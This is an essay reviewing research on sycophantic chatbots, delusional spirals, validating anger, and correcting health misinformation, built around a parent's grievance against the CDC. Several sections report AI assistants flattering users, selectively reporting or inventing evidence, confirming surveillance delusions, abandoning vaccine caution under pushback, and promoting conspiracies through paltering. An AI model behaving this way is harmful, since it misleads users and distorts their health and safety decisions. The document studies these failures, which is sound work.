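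Batista and Griffiths tested the idea on 557 people with a puzzle. Participants saw the numbers 2, 4, 6 and had three rounds to work out the rule behind them, with a chatbot supplying further examples. The rule was that all three numbers were even. Someone who guesses "numbers that go up by two" and then sees 8, 10, 12 will feel that they were right, although the example fits both rules. A random set of even numbers would probably make them think again.

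| Examples from the chatbot | Participants who found the rule | Average change in confidence (100-point scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Random sets of even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| Chosen to contradict the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Chosen to fit the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| An ordinary chatbot (GPT-5.1), with no instructions on choosing examples | 5.9% | +5.4 |

The ordinary chatbot did about as badly as the one told to confirm people's guesses. The experiment shows that an assistant can make people surer of a wrong answer using only valid examples. The puzzle was abstract and nothing was at stake, so people may respond differently when the subject is their own child.

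*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) simulates longer conversations, using vaccine safety as an example. The simulated user reasons perfectly and starts out undecided. In each of 100 rounds, the user voices an opinion, and the assistant looks at two pieces of evidence and reports one. An impartial assistant chooses at random, while a sycophantic one chooses whichever best supports the user's opinion and makes something up if neither does. Vaccines are safe in the simulation, but 40% of the pieces of evidence, such as news of one child's severe reaction, suggest that they aren't.

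Each report changes the user's odds by a factor of 1.5, so twelve more reports on one side than the other take an undecided user to odds of about 130 to 1, which is more than 99% certainty. With an impartial assistant, the user almost never became 99% sure that vaccines were dangerous. With an assistant that was always sycophantic, this happened in half of the simulated conversations, and the outcome depended on which opinion the user voiced first. Even an assistant that was sycophantic in a tenth of its replies did measurable harm.

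Stopping the assistant from making things up reduced the problem but did not remove it, because a truthful assistant can still choose which evidence to report. If each piece of evidence has a 40% chance of pointing towards danger, the chance that at least one of two does so is 1 − 0.6², or 64%. A truthful but sycophantic assistant can therefore support a frightened user in 64% of its replies, compared with 40% for an impartial one. Warning the user that the assistant might be sycophantic also helped only partly, because a suspicious user still can't tell whether the assistant is agreeing on the evidence or to flatter them.

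### What agreement does to people

Simulated users have no pride or grudges, so the theory needs to be tested on real people. In three experiments with 2,405 Americans, Cheng and colleagues compared replies that either endorsed or criticised people's behaviour in a quarrel. In two, participants imagined themselves in a quarrel taken from Reddit and read a single reply. In the third, 800 people talked with a chatbot for eight rounds about a conflict from their own lives.

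People who received endorsement rated themselves as more in the right than those who received criticism, by 62% and 43% in the imagined quarrels and by 25% in the real ones. They were also less willing to apologise or make amends, by 28%, 21% and 10% respectively. In letters to the other person, 75% of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received endorsement. The experiments included no neutral reply, so it is unclear how much of the difference came from endorsement making people stubborn and how much from criticism making them humble.

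Changing the assistant's tone is unlikely to help. Friendly and machine-like replies had about the same effect on people's judgements, and it made little difference whether participants were told that the reply came from an AI or a person. The effect was stronger on people who saw the adviser as objective. Replies that endorsed the user's side were also less likely to mention the other person's point of view. A reply to a complaint about a benefits office, for example, might leave out the possibility that a clerk never received the form.

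The effect extends beyond private quarrels to political opinions. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, by Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), reports three experiments with 3,285 participants in total. The first, with 1,083 participants, concerned gun control, and the later ones added abortion, immigration and universal healthcare, according to Hedrih's (2026) article for the psychology news site PsyPost, *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*. Some participants talked with a chatbot instructed to affirm their views, others talked with one instructed to question them, and a control group chatted about cats and dogs. Short conversations with the affirming chatbot made people's opinions more extreme and more certain, while the questioning chatbot had the opposite effect.

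The third experiment compared chatbots that gave facts with chatbots that only agreed or disagreed. Participants changed their opinions mainly because of the one-sided choice of facts, and enjoyed the conversation mainly because of the validation. This fits the simulations and suggests that removing an assistant's compliments without changing how it selects facts would make it less pleasant but not much less misleading. Participants saw the affirming chatbots as unbiased and the questioning ones as highly biased, so they were least on guard with the chatbots that were making them more extreme.

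### Conspiracy theories and an instruction to be accurate

Conspiracy theories are closer to the parent's accusation, because many of them concern secret wrongdoing by governments. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 2,724 Americans to name a theory they were unsure about. Each person then discussed it with GPT-4o, which had instructions to argue for or against it. Participants rated their belief in the theory from 0 to 100 before and after the discussion.

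| Version of GPT-4o | Average rise when it argued for the theory | Average fall when it argued against |
|---|---|---|
| Without its usual safeguards | 13.7 points | 12.1 points |
| Standard | 11.9 points | 12.9 points |
| Standard, with an instruction to use only accurate arguments | 4.8 points | 11.2 points |

Without the instruction to be accurate, the model was about as good at spreading the theories as at refuting them, and its usual safeguards made little difference. When it promoted a theory, people rated its arguments as stronger and their trust in AI rose more than when it refuted one. One participant began 49% sure that the government was spraying chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour. By the end, this person was 99% sure and calling on everyone to demand change.

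The model in these experiments was instructed to persuade, so they don't measure the effect of an assistant that is merely agreeable. They do show how far about ten messages of steady, one-sided support can move someone who started out undecided. The damage isn't necessarily permanent, since participants' belief fell below its starting level after they learned that the model had misled them and a second conversation corrected its false claims.

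Because of the accuracy instruction, the model failed to promote a theory in about 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to. It sometimes began by supporting the theory, then argued against it after considering the facts. In the other conversations, it promoted the theory less effectively. But belief still rose, because the model could mislead people with true statements by stressing the suggestive ones and leaving out the context. Costello and colleagues call this "paltering". Telling an assistant to be accurate is easy and clearly worthwhile, but the instruction also has to cover what the assistant leaves out. In the parent's conversation, an assistant that mentioned unreported reactions would also have to mention the studies that don't rely on reports.

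### Stories of persecution in real conversations

None of these experiments directly tested grievances against public bodies. Cheng and colleagues studied personal quarrels, Li and colleagues studied personal quarrels in half of their work and assorted opinions in the other half, and Rathje and colleagues studied political issues in general. The results may not carry over exactly. A friend or partner can answer back after a quarrel, which may interrupt the process, whereas an agency that ignores letters leaves the assistant's version unchallenged. But agencies publish rules, statistics and decisions, so an assistant has more to check an accusation against than it does with an argument between spouses.

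The closest evidence comes from *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study led by researchers at Anthropic. They used automated tools to classify 1.5 million conversations people had with Claude during one week in December 2025. In 0.076% of these, or about one in 1,300, they found a severe risk that the assistant would distort the user's picture of reality. That is rare, but at 100 million conversations a day, it would mean 76,000 such conversations daily.

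In one group of these conversations, users believed that others were following or watching them, and some named government agencies or intelligence services. The assistant treated coincidences and technical glitches as proof, using words such as "CONFIRMED" and "SMOKING GUN". Users asked whether they were crazy, took each confirmation as further evidence, and added new conspirators to the story. These conversations often ran to 30, 50 or more exchanges. Another group involved false medical claims, including some about vaccine safety. The assistant was cautious at first but dropped its caution when users objected, and users came to dismiss the scientific consensus as corruption.

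Most of the reality-distorting patterns that Sharma and colleagues identified grew worse as conversations went on. The assistant usually contributed by agreeing with what the user already believed, and seldom by inventing facts. Conversations in which users asked for moral verdicts, including verdicts on institutions, mostly stayed at the same level. This difference makes sense because an accusation about facts can always grow to include another agency or cover-up, while someone who has heard that an official behaved badly has less to add. Users also gave potentially distorting conversations a thumbs-up more often than they did other conversations, so a company relying on these ratings might miss the problem.

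This is evidence that the process occurs, but it doesn't establish how much the assistant contributed. Someone growing more suspicious might have accused more people without any help. The researchers also saw each conversation in isolation and relied on computer-written summaries, which were not always accurate.

In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) analysed 391,562 messages from 19 users whose conversations with chatbots had reportedly harmed them psychologically. Three of the users felt that someone was watching them. More than 70% of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic by the researchers' criteria. The chatbots often rephrased what a user had said, extended it and declared that it had enormous implications. Such a reply escalates a grievance, because the chatbot helps the user come up with the broader accusation. The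 researchers recruited people who had reportedly been harmed, so the study can't be used to estimate how common such cases are.

Both studies include plainly delusional beliefs, but most people who complain about a public body hold no such beliefs. A transcript alone may not show whether a complaint is delusional. An Australian who complained to an assistant about a Robodebt notice in 2017 might have sounded paranoid but could well have been right. An assistant that had learned to doubt every story of official persecution would have failed that person.

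## Acknowledging anger without endorsing the accusation

If a developer trained an assistant to ignore anger and stick to the facts, to avoid feeding grievances, the parent in the running example would get something like the reply that defended the agency, which was correct about measles but didn't mention the son. Therapists and doctors have long responded to what a person feels without accepting everything the person concludes from it. Researchers have tested parts of this approach, and a few have tried it with chatbots.

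### What venting does

*A meta-analytic review of anger management activities that increase or decrease arousal* (Kjærvik and Bushman, 2024) combined 154 studies with 10,189 participants to find out what relieves anger. Arousal here means the bodily excitement that comes with anger, such as a racing heart and tense muscles. Calming activities, including deep breathing and meditation, reduced anger and aggression by 0.63 standard deviations, a fairly large effect. Activities that raise arousal made almost no difference on average (a reduction of 0.02, with a 95% confidence interval from a reduction of 0.13 to an increase of 0.09). Ball sports reduced anger and jogging increased it. Punching or kicking an object had no clear effect, although many people believe that letting anger out relieves it.

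In a press release carried by Medical Xpress (2024), one of the researchers says that any good feeling from venting "actually reinforces aggression". The meta-analysis doesn't establish this for conversation, because the arousing activities it covered were physical exercise. The benefit of calming activities is also much clearer in self-reports (0.68) than in ratings by other people (0.10, not statistically significant).

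An earlier experiment by Bushman, *Does Venting Anger Feed or Extinguish the Flame?* (2002), tested a situation closer to a grievance. Students who had just received an insulting review of their essay hit a punching bag while thinking about either the reviewer or getting fit, and a third group sat quietly. Those who thought about the reviewer ended up angriest and behaved most aggressively. Since both punching groups got the same exercise, dwelling on the offender seems to have caused much of the anger and aggression.

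People can also dwell on a problem together, which psychologists call co-rumination. In 2002 Amanda Rose found that schoolchildren who did this a lot had closer friendships but also more symptoms of depression and anxiety. Unhappy children may have more problems to discuss, so the study doesn't prove that the talking made them feel worse. Still, chatbots could plausibly pose a similar risk, because they will discuss the same grievance at any hour for as long as the user likes.

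The trials of venting to a chatbot are more encouraging, at least about mood. In *AI as your ally*, Hu, Chua and colleagues (2025) asked 150 people to vent to a chatbot and in a written journal, a week apart. Participants vented about a frustrating experience with another person, and the chatbot sessions lasted ten minutes, according to Singapore Management University. The chatbot reduced anger, frustration and fear more than the journal did, but it had no clear advantage for sadness or stress, and people did not feel more supported.

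Hu, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Emotional support through AI*, then led some of 279 participants to believe they were venting to a person, while the others knew they were talking to an AI. Both groups received similar AI-written replies. Stress and loneliness fell about equally in both groups, and this time people did feel more supported. But the study had no comparison group that didn't vent, so some of the improvement may have come from the passage of time.

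These experiments measured emotions and support, not whether anyone came to understand the quarrel better. A reply can comfort a user without making them less angry, or calm them without correcting a false belief. A Robodebt recipient who stayed angry for years may have judged the scheme more accurately than one who calmed down and paid.

People can feel close to a listener without feeling less distressed. In *An Experimental Study on the Effectiveness of Disclosing Stressful Life Events* (2014), messages that helped people see an event differently reduced their distress, although this depended on how they had first written about it. Comforting messages did little except make people feel slightly closer to the sender, and that difference could have been due to chance.

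### The parts of acknowledgement

Acknowledging a grievance well involves four things:

1. naming the feeling, as a guess that the person can correct;
2. restating the event accurately, without adding motives;
3. granting whatever is established;
4. leaving open whatever is not.

There is good evidence that naming a person's emotion builds trust. *Emotional Acknowledgment* (Yu, Berg and Zlatev, 2021) examined remarks such as "You seem upset" in six studies, including one with hospital employees and others in which participants watched videos of two actors in a workplace break room. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business, people placed more trust in someone who named an emotion than in someone who did not, especially when the emotion was negative. Yu explained in a University of California newsletter item, *How noticing emotions at work can build trust*, that naming the emotion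 also built more trust than naming the situation.

The researchers' explanation does not fully apply to chatbots. They argue that acknowledging distress may commit the listener to spending time and effort, and that people take this as a sign of goodwill. An assistant can tell any number of users "you seem upset" with almost no effort. The experiment with the supposed human suggests that users may find comfort in such replies anyway, but any trust they gain is in the assistant, which may not deserve it.

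The other three parts depend on distinguishing what is valid in a person's response from what is not. The psychologist Marsha Linehan made this distinction central to dialectical behaviour therapy, which she developed, and instructed therapists to validate only what was valid. *Validation and Psychotherapy* (1997) describes six levels of validation: paying attention, reflecting back what the person said, putting into words what they left unsaid, explaining how their response makes sense given their history, recognising that it is reasonable in the present circumstances, and treating them as an equal rather than hiding behind a professional role.

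An assistant can explain how someone's history led to a belief without calling the belief reasonable. It could tell the parent, "It makes sense that you'd find it hard to trust them after hearing nothing about your son," which explains the distrust. Saying "You have good reason to think they lie about everything" would endorse the belief by justifying it. The parent's worry about the son is reasonable given the known facts, so the assistant can say so outright.

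An assistant should be more careful than a therapist about naming feelings the user hasn't expressed, since it usually can't see the user's face or hear their voice. It should also avoid claiming to share the feeling. It can instead write "That would worry most parents," which is about parents and is true regardless of who writes it.

In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) show that a model can comfort people without endorsing what they believe. They took 2,991 Reddit posts from people who were venting or seeking advice and had GPT-5.6 Luna answer each one three times, once with no special instructions, once as a close friend and once as a licensed therapist. Two other models scored the replies for comfort, for offering a different interpretation and for endorsing the user's account of causes or blame. Comfort and endorsement were almost unrelated, with a correlation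 of 0.04.

| Change from the model's ordinary reply, in standard deviations | As a friend | As a therapist |
|---|---|---|
| Comfort | +0.35 | +0.48 |
| Different interpretation | −0.08 | +0.22 |
| Endorsement | +0.21 | −0.10 |

A company that makes its assistant act like a friend may therefore increase endorsement without intending to. Venting also drew 0.31 standard deviations more endorsement than requests for advice. Members of the public rated the three kinds of reply about equally helpful and noticed only 18 of 30 instances of endorsement that two clinically trained raters had both identified. The trained raters agreed less about endorsement than about comfort, so the difference between the two can be hard to see even with training.

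### Three methods for talking with people who disagree

Several methods put acknowledgement to work in conversations across disagreement, and they differ mainly in what they do about a false claim.

| Method | What the speaker does | What happens to a false claim |
|---|---|---|
| Conversational receptiveness | Hedges, emphasises points of agreement, acknowledges the other view and phrases statements positively | The speaker may disagree openly |
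| Motivational interviewing | Builds a relationship without judging, finds out what matters to the person, offers information and accepts their decision | The speaker gives information but does not refute the claim |
| Empathetic refutational interview | Asks about concerns, affirms what lies behind them, corrects the claim and gives facts | The speaker explains why it is wrong and offers another explanation |

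*Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (Isley, Gaebler and colleagues, 2026) tested conversational receptiveness on replies to Reddit users who had asked whether they were in the wrong. Language models rewrote replies that said yes, making them more receptive while keeping the verdict, and 200 people rated the quality of both versions on a seven-point scale. The rewritten human comments scored 1.5 points higher than the originals. Models' own replies gained only 0.13 points, probably because they were already more receptive. Participants, including those who agreed that the user was in the wrong, also thought the user would be more likely to listen to the receptive version. But they were guessing about a stranger, so the experiment does not show that receptive replies actually make people more likely to listen.

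An assistant should hedge with particular care in public health. It can honestly say "I may be wrong about why nobody called", but saying "Vaccines probably don't cause autism" makes strong evidence sound weak, and a worried parent will notice the "probably".

Motivational interviewing began as a treatment for addiction. The interviewer asks open questions, reflects the answers back and encourages the person's own reasons for change. To discuss vaccine side effects, a doctor would ask what the patient has heard, offer information with the patient's permission, ask what the patient makes of it and leave the decision to them. *Piloting short empathetic refutational interview modules in clinical training* (2026) reports that health professionals have also asked for training in how to answer misinformation, which this method leaves out.

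The empathetic refutational interview fills that gap. It separates an argument from its "attitude root", the fear, value or distrust that makes the argument attractive. *Report on Experiments to develop empathetic refutational interview* (Holford, 2022) gives the example of a patient who thinks that doctors overuse vaccines. The doctor can truthfully agree that doctors sometimes overprescribe medicines, without agreeing about vaccines. With the parent, an assistant could affirm that public agencies do sometimes mishandle reports, and then explain why that does not make the measles vaccine unsafe. *Debunking health misinformation with empathy* (Schmid, 2026) proposes that this works partly by making the correction less threatening to the underlying attitude.

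### What the trials found

The Communication Initiative's *The Empathetic Refutational Interview to Tackle Vaccine Misconceptions* describes how the interview's developers first tested it online in 2022, with 2,545 people in Britain who mostly opposed vaccines or were undecided. Participants read an exchange between a medical professional and a forum user who was against vaccines. When the professional affirmed the user's concern first, participants supported the correction much more, but the effects on their willingness to accept a vaccine were small.

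In *A field test of empathetic refutational and motivational interviewing*, Fasce, Mustață and colleagues (2025) tested both methods in Romanian clinics. Thirty family doctors, trained in one method or neither, talked with 334 hesitant patients about flu or human papillomavirus (HPV) vaccines.

| | No training | Motivational interviewing | Empathetic refutational interview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Willingness to be vaccinated before the talk | 5.39 | 5.00 | 4.20 |
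| Average rise | 0.43 | 1.26 | 1.79 |
| Willingness afterwards, adjusted for the starting level and the doctor | 5.46 | 6.06 | 6.24 |
| Booked appointments, compared with no training | – | +34% | +28% (not statistically significant) |

The raw increases overstate the effect of the empathetic refutational interview, because its patients started out least willing and had the most room to rise. After adjustment, its patients were still significantly more willing than those of untrained doctors, but neither method had a significant effect on general attitudes to vaccines. Only motivational interviewing significantly increased bookings. The trial had too few doctors to establish which method is better. One doctor also admitted choosing which patients to talk to, which could have inflated the results.

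The interviews with these doctors show how easily acknowledgement can become endorsement. One doctor trained in motivational interviewing was very pleased to have stopped contradicting patients, and now always began with "Yes, it's true". That may keep a conversation friendly, but it affirms a false claim when the patient has just said that the HPV vaccine is an experiment on girls.

Affirmation also seems easier to teach than correction. *A randomized controlled trial of empathetic refutational learning* compared 167 health professionals in Britain and Finland who saw short written examples of the empathetic refutational interview with 180 who saw a standard fact-based approach. Those who saw the examples affirmed patients' concerns more often but did not try to correct misconceptions more often. An assistant trained on sample conversations could likewise learn to express sympathy without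 learning to correct misconceptions.

A team in Hong Kong built a chatbot that uses motivational interviewing. *Effects of a Theory- and Evidence-Based, Motivational Interviewing–Oriented Artificial Intelligence Digital Assistant* (2025) describes a trial with 177 adults who were hesitant about COVID-19 vaccines. For five weeks, 91 of them studied online lessons and discussed them with the chatbot, while the other 86 received links to government websites. The programme had no significant effect on vaccine hesitancy, the main outcome, but its users were afterwards more ready to be vaccinated (by 0.52 standard deviations) and trusted the government's vaccine information more (by 0.54).

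The trial can't separate the effect of the conversations from that of the five lessons, one of which was about the government's own efforts against COVID-19. Greater trust after such a lesson may be warranted, but the trial did not test whether people had become better at telling good official information from bad.

### A reply to the parent

The left column of this table, read from top to bottom, is a complete reply to the parent's message.

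| Sentence | What it does |
|---|---|
| It sounds as though you're angry with the CDC and worried about your son. | Names the feelings as a guess |
| You reported his reaction to a vaccine, and nobody called you back. | Restates the event without adding a motive |
| You're also right that the CDC reversed its advice on masks in 2020 and changed its page on vaccines and autism in 2025. | Grants what is established |
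| I don't know why nobody called, or whether your report ever reached the CDC. | Leaves open what is not established |
| But I don't think this shows that they lie about everything: the mask advice changed after new studies, although officials were also worried about supplies. | Disagrees openly, and includes a fact that helps the parent's case |
| You can judge the measles vaccine without relying on the CDC. | Separates the decision from the grievance |
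| I'd recommend it, because two doses are about 97% effective and a Danish study of more than 650,000 children found no link with autism. | Answers the question and gives a source outside the agency |
| Which vaccine did your son have, and what happened afterwards? | Asks for facts that could change the advice |
| If he had a severe allergic reaction, please talk to his doctor before he has another dose. | Treats the reaction as medical information, whoever was at fault |
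| If you tell me where you sent the report, I can help you ask what became of it. | Offers help without assuming who had a duty to call |

The second sentence is the easiest to get wrong. If the assistant changes "nobody called you back" to "they ignored you", it endorses the accusation. Ignoring someone means knowing about them and choosing not to respond, and nobody has shown that the CDC knew about the report. If the assistant writes "you feel that nobody called you back", it dismisses the complaint by treating an event as an impression that the parent might be wrong about. Both versions sound kind, so a rater checking only for warmth could easily pass them.

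### Does sympathy lend weight to the accusation?

A sceptic could argue that even careful sympathy will strengthen the parent's belief. Cheng and colleagues found that people often hear neutral replies as agreement, and the public raters in Chi and colleagues' study missed much of the endorsement they were shown. A parent may well read "that would worry most parents" as "the CDC did wrong".

Sympathy can also affect a model's judgement. Isley and colleagues, like Li and colleagues, compared a model's verdicts on a user's own story with its verdicts on the same story about a stranger. A score of 0.5 means the verdicts were equally harsh on balance, and a higher score means the model favoured the user. When the researchers told two models to be more receptive, Claude Sonnet 5's score rose from 0.47 to 0.56 and Gemini 3.7 Flash's from 0.49 to 0.54. This is especially concerning for grievances,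 because stated emotions already tend to make models less candid.

The same study found a remedy, which was to have each model write its judgement first and then rewrite it in more receptive language. The replies became much more receptive, but the scores stayed at 0.48 for Claude and 0.50 for Gemini. An assistant should therefore judge the accusation before deciding how to phrase the reply. Developers also need to check judgement and phrasing separately, as the FIGS benchmark does by scoring accuracy and sympathy separately.

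Withholding sympathy from doubtful complaints would give users more reason to read sympathy as endorsement. Suppose an assistant acknowledges anger in 95% of justified complaints and 50% of unjustified ones. Sympathy would then be evidence that nearly doubles the odds that a complaint is justified (95 / 50 = 1.9), and users would be right to treat it as support. If the assistant acknowledges anger equally often in both, its sympathy is not evidence that the complaint is justified. Users can't be expected to work this out, so the assistant also has to say plainly where it disagrees, as the reply to the parent does.

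### Is it manipulation?

The Romanian doctors tended to compare both methods to sales techniques, and they spoke of "manipulating" patients in the right direction. They had a point, because in motivational interviewing the doctor listens for remarks that favour vaccination and reinforces those. The selection is one-sided even if every remark is the patient's own. Holford explains that asking patients for their reasons should also make them less sure of their position, which patients are unlikely to guess is a purpose of the question. The empathetic refutational interview adjusts its corrections to a person's psychological profile, so a speaker could choose an explanation because the listener will accept it, even when a different one is better supported.

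But an assistant can acknowledge anger without bypassing the parent's judgement. It can tell the parent that it understands the anger but disagrees with the accusation of lying, and this openness doesn't weaken the acknowledgement. It can limit what it affirms to what it would defend as true if the parent asked. It can also ask for the parent's reasons without knowing whether they will strengthen or weaken their case. A parent who has the date of the report and a reference number should end up more confident in the complaint.

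The assistant also has to be ready to change its advice. Suppose the parent answers that the son struggled to breathe within minutes of a measles shot. The assistant should then drop its recommendation for now and tell the parent to have an allergy specialist see the boy before anyone gives him another dose. An assistant following a script written to end in a booked appointment would instead treat the reaction as one more concern to affirm and overcome.

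## Correcting false health claims without spreading general doubt

The suggested reply to the parent disputes only one accusation in the complaint. Many efforts against misinformation are less selective. A campaign that warns people about false health news may make them doubt their nurse as well as a rumour about vaccines.

### Believing less and judging better

Suppose someone reads ten false health claims and ten true ones. The numbers here are invented.

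| | False claims believed | True claims believed |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 6 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| After a general warning about misinformation | 4 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| After corrections of particular claims | 4 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

The warning and the corrections lower belief in false claims equally, but only the corrections improve discernment, the ability to tell true claims from false ones. The warning just makes the person harder to convince of anything. Researchers who asked only about false claims would count both as successes.

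General doubt is harmful because most of what people read about health is probably true. If 95 of every 100 claims are true, a warning that lowers belief in the false ones from 40% to 30% prevents half an error per 100 claims. If it also lowers belief in the true ones from 80% to 77%, it adds almost three errors. One of those errors could be a parent ignoring a real drug recall.

People also already tend to err towards doubt. *Spotting false news and doubting true news* (Pfänder and Altay, 2025) combined 67 papers with 194,438 participants from 40 countries. Participants could tell true news from false fairly well, but they were better at recognising false news as false than true news as true. Taking part in an experiment about news may make people more suspicious than they are at home.

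### What warnings and fact-checks do

In autumn 2022, researchers tested how 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong responded to fact-checks, media literacy tips and news coverage of misinformation. They tested a typical version of each measure and one redesigned to cause less suspicion. Participants saw two mock Facebook posts, then rated the accuracy of two invented claims and three true ones on a four-point scale.

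In the United States, five of the six versions lowered belief in the false claims. In Poland, both fact-checks did. But in each of these countries, four of the six versions also made people more sceptical of the true claims, and the redesigned versions were no better than the typical ones. In Hong Kong, no version significantly increased scepticism of true claims.

Fact-checks worked best. In the United States, they were the only measures that improved discernment, lowering ratings of false claims by about 0.35 points and ratings of true claims by at most about 0.1. No measure improved discernment in Poland, and news coverage that repeated false claims without context made it worse. When the researchers contacted the Americans again a week later, all the effects had disappeared. The harm from one post therefore seems small and brief, but an assistant that attached a misinformation warning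 to every health answer would repeat the exposure indefinitely.

Later studies conflict on the effects of "inoculation", which teaches people to recognise manipulative techniques before they meet them. One reanalysis of five studies found that two popular inoculation games made players more likely to call any item false, without making them better at telling true from false. A pooled analysis of 30 experiments, with 30,530 people, reached a similar conclusion about inoculation and media literacy training. But *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (2025), which covers 33 experiments and 37,025 people, reports better discernment and no general rise in scepticism. The choice of test items may explain part of the conflict. Someone who has learned to distrust emotional language will score much better when only the false items are emotional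 than when some true ones are too.

There is more agreement that being specific helps. PsyPost's *Data from 28000 people reveals which conspiracy debunking strategies tend to work* describes a meta-analysis in which checking the details of a conspiracy theory, such as its dates and numbers, tended to work better than encouraging general scepticism. Results varied widely, and some interventions seemed to strengthen belief. If an assistant tells the parent "be careful what you read about vaccines", the advice applies equally to the rumour, the Danish study and the assistant's own reply. The assistant would do better to say what the Danish researchers compared and what they found.

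### Conversations that correct a false belief

An AI can tailor a correction to what a particular person believes. *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) reported experiments with 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory. Participants described the theory and the evidence that had convinced them. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against that evidence for three rounds, or about eight minutes, while a control group discussed something unrelated. Belief fell by about 20% among those who discussed their theory and by 1% to 3% in the control group. The effect had not faded two months later.

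Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, then looked for the cause by changing one feature at a time, in experiments with 2,193 people. The conversations worked about as well when the researchers:

- told participants beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds;
- presented the exchange as a debate;
- roughly halved the length of the AI's replies;
- replaced the conversation with a single message tailored to the person;
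- told the AI to inform people and not to persuade them.

The effect shrank substantially only when researchers told the AI to persuade without facts or arguments. This is good news for anyone worried about manipulation, because an assistant apparently loses very little by being open about its purpose or simply informing people.

Asking people to justify a false belief may weaken it, as evidence can. *Using an AI-powered “street epistemologist” chatbot and reflection tasks to diminish conspiracy* (2024) describes a chatbot that weakened conspiracy beliefs this way. But questioning could also weaken true beliefs. A Robodebt recipient who had lost their payslips might have become less sure of a correct complaint if asked to justify it.

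Most of this research measured only belief in false theories, so it can't show whether discernment improved. The 2024 study offers a little evidence from the about 1.2% of participants who named a conspiracy that had really happened, such as MK Ultra, the CIA's secret mind-control experiments. Their belief did not fall, and this differed significantly from the result for false theories. But the group was so small that the estimate ranged from a 39-point fall to a 52-point rise.

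The researchers told the AI to argue against whatever theory the participant named and relied on the model to detect when the theory was true. That is reasonable in an experiment about well-known conspiracies, but it would be dangerous as a standing instruction for an assistant, because some of the accusations it argued against would be true. The same method can also be used to spread false beliefs, as in the experiments described earlier in which GPT-4o promoted conspiracy theories. An assistant should therefore decide whether a claim is false before correcting it.

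### Does it matter who seems to be speaking?

Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) tested whether people accept corrections from an AI because they see it as impartial. In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, they told some of their 955 participants that they were talking to an AI and others that they were talking to an expert. GPT-4o wrote the replies in both cases, and the label made no significant difference. Belief in conspiracy theories fell by about 10 points out of 100, and belief in other poorly supported claims, such as pseudoscience, by about 5.

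Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) got a different result in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs not because of but despite being perceived*, which studied 554 people in Britain and the United States who disliked the COVID-19 vaccine and believed a conspiracy theory about the disease. Belief fell by 7 points when participants knew they were talking to an AI, and by about 13 when they thought they were talking to a student, a journalist or a trainee social worker. They also considered the supposed human more neutral.

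People may particularly want to hear from a person about health, or the public may have grown warier of AI between the two studies. The methods could also have contributed. Ballot and colleagues excluded 87 people who doubted that their partner was human, and those who remained may have been easier to persuade. In the earlier study, only 45% of those who supposedly met an expert clearly described a human afterwards, which would have hidden part of any difference.

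An assistant shouldn't pretend to be human, so the 7-point fall is probably the better guide to what it can achieve on health. It may achieve less with users who think it has taken a political side, since *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* shows that people find a model less persuasive when they think it is biased. On vaccines, where federal advice has become a partisan issue, an assistant has a practical reason as well as a moral one to give supporters of both parties the same answer.

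### Elections, antisemitism and breaking news

Beliefs tied to a person's politics seem harder to shift. *Dialogues on Democracy* (Hopkins, Costello and colleagues) tested conversations about the 2020 US presidential election on conservatives, most of whom had voted for Donald Trump. Evidence tailored to the participant lowered belief that fraud had changed the outcome by 2.5 points out of 100 in one experiment and 2.8 in another. In the second experiment, an AI that rejected the claim without giving any facts lowered this belief by 3.3 points. But only the evidence made participants less sure of their own account of what had gone wrong, by about 3 points. Contradiction alone may slightly weaken people's belief in a claim without changing their reasons for it.

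Antisemitic conspiracy theories proved easier to shift, even though they are centuries old and tied to prejudice. In *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, Rabb, Levontin and colleagues studied 1,224 Americans who believed at least one such theory. Talking with Claude 3.5 Sonnet reduced belief by 16% relative to an unrelated conversation. It also reduced belief more than a message that called the belief a dangerous conspiracy theory but offered no counterarguments. About half of the immediate reduction remained a month later.

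Breaking news is also difficult because there may be few facts to offer. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments run within days of the attempt to assassinate Trump in July 2024 and the assassination of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. Conversations with an AI lowered participants' belief in their theories by about 7 points compared with unrelated conversations, and by about 6 compared with reading a list of the known facts. After the attempt on Trump, when the gunman's motives were unknown, the AI relied less on evidence and more on advice to be cautious while so little was known.

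In the first weeks of a new disease, "nobody knows yet" is a fair answer both to someone who is sure there was a plot and to an agency official who is sure there wasn't. An assistant that urged caution only on the agency's critics would be defending the agency and presenting that as open-mindedness.

### Did anyone's trust in institutions change?

These studies offer only fragments of an answer, because the researchers set out to change particular beliefs.

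| Study | Closest measure of institutional trust | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) | Trust in institutions before the conversation | People with more trust changed their minds more |
| Hopkins and colleagues | Expecting a fair count in the 2024 election | No significant change in the first experiment |
| Costello, Rabb and colleagues, Trump study | Trust in the official explanation | No significant change |
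| Costello, Rabb and colleagues, Kirk study | Trust in the official explanation | 5 points higher than after an unrelated conversation, but not significantly higher than after reading the facts |

The other studies are less directly relevant to this question. Rabb and colleagues measured attitudes to Jews, which improved among the 266 participants who began with an unfavourable view. Ballot and colleagues asked how neutral the speaker seemed.

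The first result in the table is discouraging for cases like the parent's, because the people who trust institutions least are the hardest to persuade. But a correction can succeed without restoring any trust. The parent could accept the measles vaccine and still think poorly of the CDC.

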